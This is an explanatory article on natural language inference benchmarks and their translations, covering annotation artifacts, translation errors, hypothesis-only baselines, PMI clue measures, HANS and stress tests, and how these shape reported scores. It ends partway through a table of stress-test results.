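# Translation and annotation artifacts in natural language inference benchmarks, and what they do to the scores

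## What natural language inference benchmarks are and how they are translated

In natural language inference (NLI), a person or machine reads two sentences, takes the first (the premise) as given, and judges how the second (the hypothesis) relates to it. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the two conflict, and neutral if the premise leaves the hypothesis open. *XNLIeu* (Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a Basque version of an NLI benchmark, gives the premise "Yesterday I saw an octopus at the beach". This entails "I was at the beach yesterday", contradicts "Yesterday I spent the whole day at home", and is neutral towards "Octopi are my favourite animals".

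Researchers use large sets of such pairs, with known labels, as benchmarks for language models. A model's score is usually the percentage of pairs it labels correctly. If the three labels are equally common, random guessing scores about 33%. English has several large sets, but for many other languages the only NLI data is a translation of an English set (Keinan and Tsarfaty, 2026, *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*). A score in Swahili or Turkish therefore depends on what paid workers wrote in English, how a person or program translated it, and whether the English label is still correct for the translation. Each of these can raise or lower the score even if the model's ability to draw inferences stays the same.

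### How workers write the English pairs

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) was the first set large enough to train a neural network on. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes how its 570,152 pairs were collected. Nearly all the premises are photo captions from an existing collection, Flickr30k. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw captions without the photos and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

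Under this procedure, workers start from a label and write a sentence to fit it, rather than labeling existing pairs of sentences. They do this repeatedly and form habits. Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, reports that workers who needed a neutral hypothesis often repeated most of the premise and added a phrase, so that "There is a duck" became "There is a duck in a pond".

Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. If one says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic, they contradict each other if they report the same sinking, but the pair is neutral if they report two. Using photo captions resolved this ambiguity, because a worker can safely assume that two sentences about one photo describe one event. For about a tenth of the pairs, including all those in the development and test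 sets, four more workers chose a label without knowing the writer's. Bowman and colleagues took as the final or "gold" label whatever at least three of the five people had chosen. There was such a majority for 98% of these pairs, and all five people agreed on 58%.

The cost of captions was narrowness: they contain little about time, opinion or belief. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept the procedure and widened the sources. Their Multi-Genre corpus, MultiNLI, takes its premises from ten kinds of American English text:

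- face-to-face conversations
- telephone conversations
- government documents
- fundraising letters
- the report of the 9/11 Commission
- non-fiction from Oxford University Press
- the magazine *Slate*
- Berlitz travel guides
- *Verbatim*, a magazine about language
- fiction

As in SNLI, each worker saw one premise and wrote one hypothesis per label; 387 people took part. The corpus has 392,702 training pairs and 20,000 each for development and testing. Four other workers relabelled every development and test pair, and individual labels matched the majority 88.7% of the time, almost the same rate as in SNLI. The training pairs have only the writer's label.

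### XNLI, step by step

The best-known multilingual benchmark, *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018), grew out of MultiNLI. The MultiNLI test set could not be translated because its labels were private, so Conneau, Lample and colleagues first collected new English pairs. They drew 250 new premises from each of MultiNLI's ten sources and had the same pool of workers write three hypotheses for each premise, for a total of 7,500 pairs. Four other workers relabelled every pair, and 93% of pairs reached a three-vote majority. Their official corpus page, *The Cross-Lingual NLI Corpus (XNLI)*, divides the pairs into 5,000 for testing and 2,500 for development.

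Professional translators, hired through an online platform, then translated all of this into 14 languages: Arabic, Bulgarian, Chinese, French, German, Greek, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese. They translated premises and hypotheses separately so that the context of one would not influence the translation of the other. As a result, a word that appears in both English sentences can be translated differently in each. For the *English translation of the Slovene Natural Language Inference Dataset SI-NLI-en 1.0*, seven translation students instead corrected machine output with each premise and all its hypotheses in view.

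Conneau and colleagues copied the labels for the XNLI translations from the English originals. They relabelled only a small set of translations, in French, as a check, and the results reassured them.

Human translators worked only on XNLI's development and test sets. For the training data, Conneau and colleagues ran MultiNLI's English training set through their company's machine translation systems and released the output as a separate download. Models are often trained on these machine-translated pairs.

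They had three reasons to translate rather than collect new hypotheses in each language. First, translation keeps the sets as alike as possible by removing an "unwanted degree of freedom", since speakers of different languages might fill in the same prompt differently. Second, it let them rely on workers they already trusted instead of training a new pool for each language. Third, it makes the languages interchangeable, so one could test an Urdu premise against a Bulgarian hypothesis. About 1.5 million such combinations exist, though the paper does not use them.

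The first reason is a good one for comparing languages, but it also leads to the design's greatest weakness, which is that translated examples don't show what a Swahili speaker would have written from the same prompt. Conneau and colleagues list the failure to capture cultural differences among XNLI's limitations. They cite research on sentiment in which such differences caused most of the disagreement between judgements of Arabic sentences and judgements of their English translations.

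Before XNLI, Agić and Schluter (2017), in *Baselines and Test Data for Cross-Lingual Inference*, had experts translate the first 1,332 SNLI test pairs by hand into Arabic, French, Russian and Spanish. They too copied the labels, but their annotators then checked that each label was still correct.

### Benchmarks translated by machine

Professional translation is slow and expensive, and many later benchmarks do without it. *Data and Representation for Turkish Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports that Amazon's translation service translated all of SNLI and nearly all of MultiNLI into Turkish in five days for about $2,000, compared with an estimated $100,000 to build two such corpora from scratch. A team of bilingual speakers then judged a sample of the translations, and the paper concludes that machine translation is good enough for research in Turkish.

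*HebNLI*, by Merhav Fine, Maylik and colleagues, used Google's Gemini model to translate about 303,000 MultiNLI pairs into Hebrew. It left out three of MultiNLI's ten sources. *Verbatim* depended too heavily on English to translate, and the two conversation sources had too many broken sentences and filler words. The Hebrew benchmark therefore contains no conversation because of the model's limits in translation, rather than because of how people use Hebrew.

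Heredia and colleagues released their Basque test in two versions, the raw machine translation and one post-edited (corrected) by professional translators. CMNLI is a second machine translation of MultiNLI into Chinese, besides the one that comes with XNLI. Hu, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *OCNLI*, used it to check results they had obtained with XNLI's training data. Språkbanken Text's *SweNLI 1.0* combines machine-translated Swedish training data with a test set that people translated and adapted from a different English source, the small FraCaS collection.

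| Benchmark | Test pairs | Training pairs | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,332 SNLI pairs, four languages | translated by people | none | Agić and Schluter |
| XNLI, 14 languages | translated by people | translated by machine | Conneau and colleagues |
| Turkish SNLI and MultiNLI | translated by machine | translated by machine | *Data and Representation for Turkish Natural Language Inference* |
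| Basque XNLI, first version | translated by machine | translated by machine | Heredia and colleagues |
| Basque XNLI, second version | translated by machine, then corrected | translated by machine | Heredia and colleagues |
| HebNLI | translated by machine | translated by machine | Merhav Fine and colleagues |
| CMNLI | translated by machine | translated by machine | Hu and colleagues |
| SweNLI | translated by people | translated by machine | Språkbanken Text |

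### One pair on its way into Turkish

An invented example shows where problems can arise. Suppose a worker is given the premise "A boy got off the ferry" and has to write a sentence that is definitely false. She writes, "Nobody but a girl got off the ferry."

The first problem comes from how workers write the hypotheses. The word "nobody" makes it easy to write a false statement, and if many workers use it, the word alone becomes a sign of contradiction. A model can then guess the label without using the premise. Such a pattern is called an annotation artifact.

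The second comes from translation. *Data and Representation for Turkish Natural Language Inference* warns that "A boy is running" and "A girl is running" can become the same Turkish sentence, because the gender-neutral word *çocuk* can stand for both "boy" and "girl". In the invented pair, the premise now means "A child got off the ferry" and the hypothesis "Nobody but a child got off the ferry". Both translations are fluent and defensible, but the sentences no longer conflict, since the premise does not settle whether anyone else got off. The right label is now neutral, so this counts as a translation error, which for a benchmark means a change of meaning that can make the label wrong.

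The third problem is that the label is copied from the English file, so the Turkish pair is also marked as a contradiction. A model that interprets the Turkish correctly and answers "neutral" loses the point, while one that merely reacts to the Turkish for "nobody" gets it. Here the two faults combine to reward the model that understands the text less well.

XNLI's official page pairs a Bulgarian premise, roughly that perfection is unattainable, with the hypothesis that you can be perfect if you try hard enough, and wrongly labels the pair as entailment. A French example on the page has the same fault. Translation probably did not cause either error, and the errors may be limited to the web page.

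Translated text tends to differ from text first written in the same language, even when the translation keeps the meaning. Keinan and Tsarfaty describe these differences, known as translationese, as a tendency to be simpler, more literal and closer in structure to the source. For instance, a Hebrew translation from English may keep English word order and use separate words for what Hebrew would express in the form of a single word. Machine translation and post-editing strengthen the tendency, but human translators produce it too. Hu and colleagues quote a sentence from XNLI's human-translated Chinese development set about Louisa May Alcott and Nathaniel Hawthorne living on Pinckney Street in Boston. The translation keeps the American setting, leaves the names in Roman letters, and uses long relative clauses, which are common in English but avoided in Chinese. Of the Chinese development examples,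 11.6% contain more than ten Roman letters, which is extremely rare in everyday Chinese.

A translation artifact, in the narrower sense, is a systematic change that translation makes to the surface of the text, such as a change in word choice or in how many words the premise and hypothesis share. Unlike a translation error, it leaves the label correct, so relabelling will not reveal it.

### Three ways to use a translated benchmark

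Most NLI scores come from fine-tuned models, which are trained first on a large body of text and then on labelled pairs. If those pairs exist only in English, there are three common ways to get a score in another language, and each uses translated text at a different point.

In **zero-shot transfer**, a multilingual model trains on the original English pairs, which people wrote directly in English, and is tested on pairs translated into another language, such as Swahili. In **translate-train**, a machine first translates the training pairs into Swahili, so the model trains on machine translations and, with XNLI, is tested on human translations. In **translate-test**, the model works in English, and a machine translates the Swahili test into English. With XNLI this is back-translation, because the Swahili test was itself translated from English. Heredia and colleagues left translate-test out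 of their Basque experiments because they judged that returning a translated test to its original language would not support meaningful conclusions.

Large generative models allow a fourth option, zero-shot prompting, in which the model receives the test pair without any fine-tuning. This differs from zero-shot transfer, which involves training on English pairs.

When Conneau and colleagues first ran XNLI, with models that are now long out of date, translate-test gave the best results in every language. It still scored lower in French, at 70.4%, than the 73.7% reached in English. The average difference between English and the other languages is called the cross-lingual transfer gap. Conneau and colleagues suggested that translation errors, changes of style or artifacts of the translation systems might account for the gap they found, though many readers take the transfer gap as a measure of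 how much ability a model loses outside English.

### What readers conclude from a score

A score is the percentage of examples for which the model's label matches the benchmark's. Its validity is how well it supports a particular conclusion, so the same score can be more valid for one conclusion than for another. Readers usually draw two conclusions from NLI scores.

One explanation for a high score is that the model can do inference. Williams and colleagues argue for this reading. Translation and question answering require understanding plus some other hard skill, such as retrieving facts from memory, so a failure there is difficult to interpret. NLI, they argue, requires nothing difficult except a grasp of what the sentences mean. Another version of the MultiNLI paper, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus*, goes further and claims that a model without that grasp is bound to fail on at least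 some typical examples. This may well be true, but it is a weaker claim than readers tend to assume, because a model can fail on some examples and still score 80%. How much a high score proves depends on how many pairs a model could label correctly without understanding the sentences, and the claim doesn't include an estimate of that number.

The other conclusion is that the model can do inference in this language as people use it. The XNLI corpus page describes a narrower test, of inference in languages for which a system has only English training data. Closely matched translations are an advantage for measuring that kind of transfer. The wider conclusion also assumes that translated Swahili is an adequate substitute for Swahili, and Keinan and Tsarfaty argue that translated benchmarks cannot test this assumption. When a model is trained and tested on translated text, its score cannot be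 used to distinguish competence in the language from skill at handling translations.

Some benchmark builders have already acted on that doubt. For *CLUE*, a suite of nine Chinese language tasks, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2020) chose OCNLI over the Chinese portion of XNLI because, they said, OCNLI was not translated. Its premises come from Chinese sources, and Chinese university students wrote its hypotheses.

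## Tests that hide the premise

The label of an NLI pair describes how two sentences relate, so someone who sees only the hypothesis should not be able to work it out. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, illustrates this with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool", whose label changes with the premise. The label is entailment if the premise is "Two boys are swimming in the pool", neutral if it is "Two girls are playing basketball", and contradiction if it is "Two women are swimming in the pool".

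The hypothesis-only test checks whether a benchmark's hypotheses contain clues to their labels. Researchers delete the premises from the training and test sets, train a new classifier on the hypotheses and their labels, and count how many test labels it gets right. If the hypotheses carry no clues, the classifier can do no better than give every pair the most common label. That strategy scores 34.3% on SNLI's test set and about 35% on MultiNLI's, and it scores higher on benchmarks with less evenly distributed labels.

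### Scores on the English benchmarks

Three papers introduced the test for these benchmarks in 2018, independently of one another. Tsuchiya used the simplest classifier, Naive Bayes. For each label y, and a hypothesis made up of the words w₁ to wₙ, it computes

P(y) × P(w₁ | y) × … × P(wₙ | y)

which is the label's overall frequency multiplied by the probability of each word in hypotheses with that label. It then picks the label with the largest product. The method ignores word order and has no information about what the words mean, yet it labelled nearly two thirds of SNLI's test pairs correctly.

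*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network that reads the hypothesis in both directions. Later papers repeated the test with language models already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) used BERT, and *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) used RoBERTa. Where the table gives two figures for MultiNLI, the first is for pairs from the same kinds of text as the training data and the second for pairs from other kinds.

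| Benchmark | Classifier | Accuracy from hypotheses alone | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Naive Bayes | 63.3% | Tsuchiya |
| SNLI | fastText | 67.0% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| SNLI | two-way neural network | 69.0% | Poliak and colleagues |
| SNLI | BERT | 70.1% | Feng and colleagues |
| MultiNLI | fastText | 53.9%, 52.3% | Gururangan and colleagues |
| MultiNLI | two-way neural network | 55.5%, 55.2% | Poliak and colleagues |
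| MultiNLI | RoBERTa | 62.0% | Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues |

Better classifiers find more clues in the same corpus, so each figure is a minimum for what a classifier could extract. The figure also depends on the amount of training data. RoBERTa scored 56.8% on MultiNLI after training on 8,500 hypotheses and 62.0% after training on all 393,000.

A classifier with no clues would still get a third of the labels right by guessing, so a score of 67% overstates the share of hypotheses that can be labeled from their wording alone. For a rough correction, suppose that the classifier can identify the labels of a share s of the hypotheses with certainty and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/3. Setting this equal to 0.67 gives an s of about 0.5 for SNLI, and 0.62 gives about 0.43 for MultiNLI. Real clues vary in strength, so the hypotheses don't divide this cleanly, but about half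 is a fairer estimate for SNLI than two thirds.

Poliak and colleagues ran their network on ten English datasets, and on six it beat always guessing the most common label. It gained 35 points over that baseline on SNLI and 20 on MultiNLI, the only two of the ten whose hypotheses people had written to fit a label. But it also gained 21 points on a dataset whose hypotheses a program had generated from templates, such as "Experts were sentient" (true) and "The campaign was sentient" (false). A classifier can do well on this dataset by learning what kinds of things are sentient, which is knowledge about the world and arguably part of understanding language. SNLI's clues are harder to defend in this way, because containing the word "sleeping" doesn't make a sentence false.

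The network gained nothing on the other four datasets. These are also the four smallest, with about 10,000 examples or fewer, and a network trained from scratch may have had too little to learn from. One of them is SICK, whose sentences were made by applying hand-written rules to existing ones. Tsuchiya also found no gain on SICK, and suggests that the rules may explain the difference from SNLI, since both corpora describe similar scenes. That is plausible, but Tsuchiya's classifier had only 4,500 SICK pairs to train on, against some 549,000 for SNLI. It had barely learned to tell the labels apart, and answered "neutral" for all but eight of the 4,927 test pairs.

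### The clues that workers leave

Gururangan and colleagues trace the clues to shortcuts that workers probably took to write quickly. The hypotheses written for one SNLI premise, "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", show the main ones. The entailment hypothesis, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", replaces the woman and the men with "people" and the exact number with "at least three". The neutral hypothesis, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", adds a purpose. The contradiction hypothesis, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", uses "not".

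In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) measured how consistently such words and phrases occur with one label in the training sets. The percentages below show how many of the hypotheses containing each phrase have the label in question.

| Label | What workers tend to do | In SNLI | In MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | deny something outright | "Nobody" 99.7% | "There are no" 92.4% |
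| Neutral | add a cause, purpose or detail | "tall human" 99.7% | "because he was" 77.8% |
| Entailment | use vaguer or more general words | "outdoors" 78.8% | "There is an" 68.8% |

Some of the clues depend on the photographs behind SNLI. "Sleeping" is a sign of contradiction because it rules out almost any activity a caption might describe, and "naked" is one because it contradicts any description of clothing. "Cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photos show dogs. To write entailed sentences, workers replaced "dog" with "animal" and "guitar" with "instrument". The instructions may have encouraged these habits. Their sample answers, quoted earlier, include "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick", and Gururangan and colleagues think these primed the workers.

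Hypothesis length is also a clue to the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Half of all hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. This makes sense if workers wrote neutral sentences by adding to the premise and entailed ones by cutting it down. The differences are smaller in MultiNLI, where Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues found average lengths of 12.5 for neutral, 11.4 for entailment and 11.0 for contradiction in a sample of 8,500 pairs.

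No single clue accounts for much of the accuracy, since even the most predictive words are fairly rare, but short phrases together account for much of it. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier that used only patterns of up to three words, some with gaps, and it scored 64.4% on SNLI and 52.9% on MultiNLI, close to fastText's scores. Limited to single words, it scored about 60% and 50%.

Such clues don't make any particular example wrong. "Nobody is outside" may correctly contradict its premise, and a checker who reads that pair will approve it. Feng and colleagues point out that the pattern is visible only across the whole dataset, so inspecting examples one at a time cannot reveal it. A translator likewise has no reason to notice that a faithful translation preserves a clue.

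### Measuring a single clue

To rank clues, researchers use pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Dividing the top and bottom by p(word) gives a form that is easier to read:

PMI(word, label) = ln [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

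The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the label's share of the word's uses to its share of the whole dataset. A PMI of zero means that the word doesn't help predict the label, and a positive PMI means that the two occur together more often than expected by chance. With three equally common labels, the highest possible PMI is ln 3, or about 1.10, for a word that occurs with only one label.

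Students wrote the hypotheses in OCNLI, a Chinese benchmark, in Chinese. Hu and colleagues list 任何 ("any") as its strongest clue to a label. The word occurs 472 times, 439 of them in contradictions, a share of 0.930. If a third of all pairs are contradictions, the PMI is ln(0.930/0.333), or about 1.03, while Hu and colleagues report 1.02. The difference could arise if contradictions make up slightly more than a third of the pairs, or if the reported figure includes smoothing.

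English has the same clue. In the MultiNLI sample that Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues examined, 169 of the 208 uses of "any" were in contradictions. The Chinese writers were not translating, so the pattern probably comes from the task of writing a false sentence rather than from English. Hypothesis-only accuracy is also similar, at about 65% on OCNLI.

PMI overrates rare words. A word that occurs only once has all its uses under one label, so it gets the maximum score. Gururangan and colleagues correct for this by smoothing: they add 100 to the raw counts, so that a word needs many uses before it can score highly. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues also smoothed, and their figures show the effect. Without smoothing, "nothing" (43 of 47 uses in contradictions) scores 1.01 and "no" (407 of 461) scores 0.97. With smoothing, "no" scores 0.931 and "nothing" scores 0.721. The smoothed order is more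 useful because "no" occurs about ten times as often and so can reveal far more labels.

### The same clues after translation

A good translation should preserve most of these clues. If the English contains "nobody", the translation should contain an equivalent, and a hypothesis that adds a purpose in English will normally add one in Turkish. Correcting translation errors therefore won't remove the clues, and may even make them clearer.

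Conneau and colleagues ranked the words in XNLI's human-translated hypotheses by mutual information with the labels. In every language, a translation of "no", "not" or "never" was among the top two clues to contradiction. They accepted such clues as an "unavoidable property" of NLI with natural sentences, and expected a classifier given only one of the two sentences to do no better on XNLI than the 53% that fastText had reached on MultiNLI.

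Both judgements now look too lenient. The 53% reflected the limits of fastText, and RoBERTa has since reached 62% on the English data. The word lists show that the clues persist when people write sentences to fit a label and others translate them, but this doesn't make the clues "unavoidable", because other ways of producing natural sentence pairs might leave weaker ones.

Keinan and Tsarfaty ran the full test on HebNLI, the machine translation of MultiNLI into Hebrew. They trained two classifiers on 1,900 hypotheses per label and tested them on 708 others, divided equally among the labels, so chance was 33.3%. A classifier based on weighted word counts scored 47.0%. A multilingual encoder (a pretrained model that turns text into numbers for a classifier to use), fine-tuned on the same hypotheses, scored 57.8%. Both scores exceed chance by more than the margin of error, which is 3.6 points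 either way, so much of HebNLI can be solved without its premises.

The Hebrew result shows that machine translation leaves plenty of clues for a classifier to find, but not whether translation made those clues stronger or weaker. The 57.8% is close to the 56.8% that RoBERTa reached on English MultiNLI with a training set of similar size, but the models and test items differ, and HebNLI leaves out three of MultiNLI's sources. A proper comparison would train the same multilingual encoder on the English originals of the same Hebrew hypotheses.

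Keinan and Tsarfaty also tested LCHAIM, a Hebrew translation of another English corpus, ConTRoL. Their classifiers scored 43.5% and 46.6%, lower than on HebNLI but still above chance. The size of the problem therefore varies between translated benchmarks, so a figure for one should not be applied to the others.

*AmericasNLI* (Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues, 2021) is a harder test of whether the clues survive translation. It covers ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, including Quechua, Guaraní and Aymara. Crowd workers wrote the test sentences in English, people translated them into Spanish for XNLI, and people then translated part of that Spanish version into the ten languages. One of the paper's training methods used machine translations from Spanish into each language. These were very poor, scoring between 0.01 and 3.26 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a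 human one on a scale up to 100.

Even so, a model trained on those translations but shown only the hypotheses averaged 44.2% across the ten languages. With the premises restored, the same method averaged 49.1%, the best result in the paper. Ebrahimi and colleagues present the 49.1% as surprisingly good for languages with so little data, and for practical purposes it may be. It is much weaker evidence of inference in Quechua or Aymara, because a model that never sees a premise gets about 11 of the roughly 16 points by which the full method beats chance.

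### How far the test reaches

A high hypothesis-only score shows that a dataset contains the clues, but not that any model trained on full pairs relies on them. Keinan and Tsarfaty make this point about their own figures, and *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) draw the same distinction. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in NLI data and models, goes a little further and treats above-chance scores as a sign that models learn to exploit the clues. That is certainly true of the hypothesis-only classifier, which has nothing else to use. A model that sees both sentences can also use the premise, so finding out whether it relies on the clues requires different experiments.

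A low score is also easy to misread, because it may only mean that the classifier was weak or had too few examples, as with SICK. More fundamentally, some clues can be detected only from the two sentences together. Feng and colleagues built two artificial datasets to show this. In one, they copied each SNLI pair three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. Every hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels, so a hypothesis-only classifier can only guess, while a model given the premise can read the answer from it.

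A test that hides the hypothesis and keeps the premise would catch that trick, so the other dataset splits the clue between the sentences, with one code word added to the premise and one to the hypothesis. A in the premise with B in the hypothesis means entailment, A with F means contradiction, and A with D means neutral. Two other premise words have similar sets of pairings. The two code words together always give the label, though neither reveals anything about it alone. A model could therefore score 100% without understanding a sentence, and the dataset would still pass both tests.

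They then looked for something similar in the real SNLI. Their BERT classifier scored 70.1% on hypotheses alone and 88.3% on full pairs. When they gave it the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. In one of these pairs, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The training set has several examples in which a child smiles at a camera in the premise and cries in the hypothesis, so "camera" with "crying" suggests contradiction.

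Feng and colleagues count all such cases as artifacts because a single noun would be useless to a person. That may be a little strict. Another of their examples pairs "train" with a hypothesis about a boy playing with toys, and a person might reasonably take "train" as weak evidence for entailment. Still, a model that answers from one noun has not determined how the two sentences relate, and the hypothesis-only test could not have found the pattern.

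Lexical overlap, the share of words that the premise and hypothesis have in common, is a more ordinary clue of this kind. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Gururangan and colleagues also cite earlier work that found overlap to be a strong predictor of the label in SICK, where neither hypothesis-only classifier had found any clues. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect overlap because it never sees the premise. This is a serious limitation for translated benchmarks such as XNLI, whose translators handled premises and hypotheses separately and so may have changed the overlap.

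## Whether models rely on the shortcuts

A model that sees both sentences may use the premise, the clues in the hypothesis, or both, and its accuracy alone does not show which. Researchers have tried to find out by picking test items on which the clues fail, building new items on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, and changing the premise to see whether the model's answer changes.

Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used English models fine-tuned on SNLI or MultiNLI. They remain relevant to translated benchmarks because zero-shot transfer and translate-train usually involve fine-tuning on MultiNLI, in English or in translation.

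### Easy and hard test items

Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into an "easy" subset, which their fastText classifier had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and a "hard" subset containing the rest. They then trained three of the strongest NLI models of the time on full premise-hypothesis pairs and scored them on each subset. The MultiNLI figures below are for test items from the same kinds of text as the training data.

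| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on the clues. The gaps of 21 to 30 points suggest some reliance but are a poor measure of how much. fastText got every hard item wrong, so the clues it uses favor the wrong label on those items, and a model that used only those clues would score 0%. DIIN scored 72.7% on hard SNLI items, so it must rely a good deal on the premise. Hard items may also be hard for other reasons, such as a disputed label.

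Deleting the easy items from a dataset would not remove the clues. If researchers deleted every contradiction containing "no", the remaining hypotheses with that word would be neutral or entailed, so the word would become a clue to those labels. They would also lose examples of real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, kept all the training pairs but weighted them differently. Each pair's weight was roughly 1/P(y | h), where P(y | h) is the probability that a hypothesis-only classifier gives to the correct label. An entailment containing "nobody" therefore gets much more weight than a contradiction containing it.

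With a moderate version of these weights, the gap between DIIN's easy and hard scores on SNLI shrank from 19.7 points to 5.3. Its accuracy on the whole test set fell from 87.0% to 78.9%, even though its accuracy on hard items rose slightly. Part of that fall is probably due to the model relying less on the clues. The weighting itself may have caused the rest, since on MultiNLI the same method lowered accuracy even on hard items, from 66.2% to 62.2%.

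The weighting helped on JOCI, where it raised the MultiNLI-trained model's accuracy from 41.2% to 48.6%. JOCI's hypotheses were not written to fit a label, and MultiNLI's clues are slightly misleading there.

*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which a model receives SNLI hypotheses with uninformative premises. RoBERTa was 23.3 points more accurate on easy hypotheses than on hard ones, and did worse than chance on the hard ones. This shows that the hypothesis alone can determine the model's answer. It is less certain how often this happens with normal premises, because a model may behave differently on inputs unlike its training data. Elazar and colleagues, in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, raise this objection to tests that remove the premise, and it partly applies here too.

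### Word overlap and HANS

Hypothesis-only classifiers cannot detect lexical overlap, so it needs a separate test. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MultiNLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and found 2,158 labeled entailment and 261 labeled something else. A model trained on this data could learn that such hypotheses always follow from their premises.

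Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), contains 30,000 pairs for which that rule is right exactly half the time. One pair has the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". The premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it.

A program generated the pairs from 30 templates, ten for each of three versions of the rule. In the general version, the hypothesis reuses words from the premise in any order. In the "subsequence" version, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as when "The doctor near the actor danced" is followed by "The actor danced". In the "constituent" version, the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise, as when "If the artist slept, the actor ran" is followed by "The artist slept". HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so McCoy and colleagues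 counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" answers as non-entailment.

BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on the MultiNLI test set. On HANS, it correctly labeled at least 95% of the entailed pairs in each of the three groups, but only 16%, 4% and 16% of the non-entailed pairs. Guessing would score 50%. On pairs where the hypothesis only swapped the premise's subject and object, BERT scored 0%.

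People find HANS difficult too, but they don't make the same one-sided errors. Crowd workers scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed ones, while three linguists averaged 97% overall.

HANS does not show that BERT's 84% on MultiNLI was mostly an illusion. Pairs with complete overlap make up only about 0.6% of MultiNLI's training set (2,419 of 392,702), so the overlap rule in its strict form can't account for much of the score. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% on every part of HANS and barely changed on MultiNLI (84.4%, compared with 84.1%). Some of the improvement on HANS came from memorising templates. When they left entailed passive sentences out of the added data, BERT got all of those wrong.

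*UNMASK* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that looks for shortcuts and trains the model to depend on them less. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 9.5% to 54.3%, although it varied widely between training runs, and its MultiNLI accuracy fell by less than a point. HANS exposes a serious fault that barely lowers a model's MultiNLI score, so a HANS score cannot be used to estimate how inflated a MultiNLI score is.

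### The stress tests

Partial overlap is much more common than complete overlap, and some of the tests in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) are relevant to it. The researchers first read errors made by a leading MultiNLI model. In one sample of 100 errors, they attributed 29 to word overlap and 13 to negation. They then wrote programs to generate many similar problems.

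The tests have three parts. Competence tests require reasoning about opposites or numbers. Distraction tests add words that are always true, so the correct label stays the same. The noise test adds spelling mistakes. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among six models, all older than BERT.

| Part | Test | What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original MultiNLI items | nothing | 63.5–74.2% |
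| Competence | Antonyms | "I love the Cinderella story" is paired with "I hate the Cinderella story" | 6.3–36.4% |
| Competence | Numbers | "350 pounds of cement" becomes "less than 750 pounds" | 21.2–31.3% |
| Distraction | Word overlap | "and true is true" follows the hypothesis | 47.2–58.3% |
| Distraction | Negation | "and false is not true" follows the hypothesis | 39.5–52.4% |
| Distraction | Length mismatch | "and true is true" follows the premise five times | 48.0–63.7% |
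| Noise | Spelling | one word contains a typing error | 51.1–68.3% |

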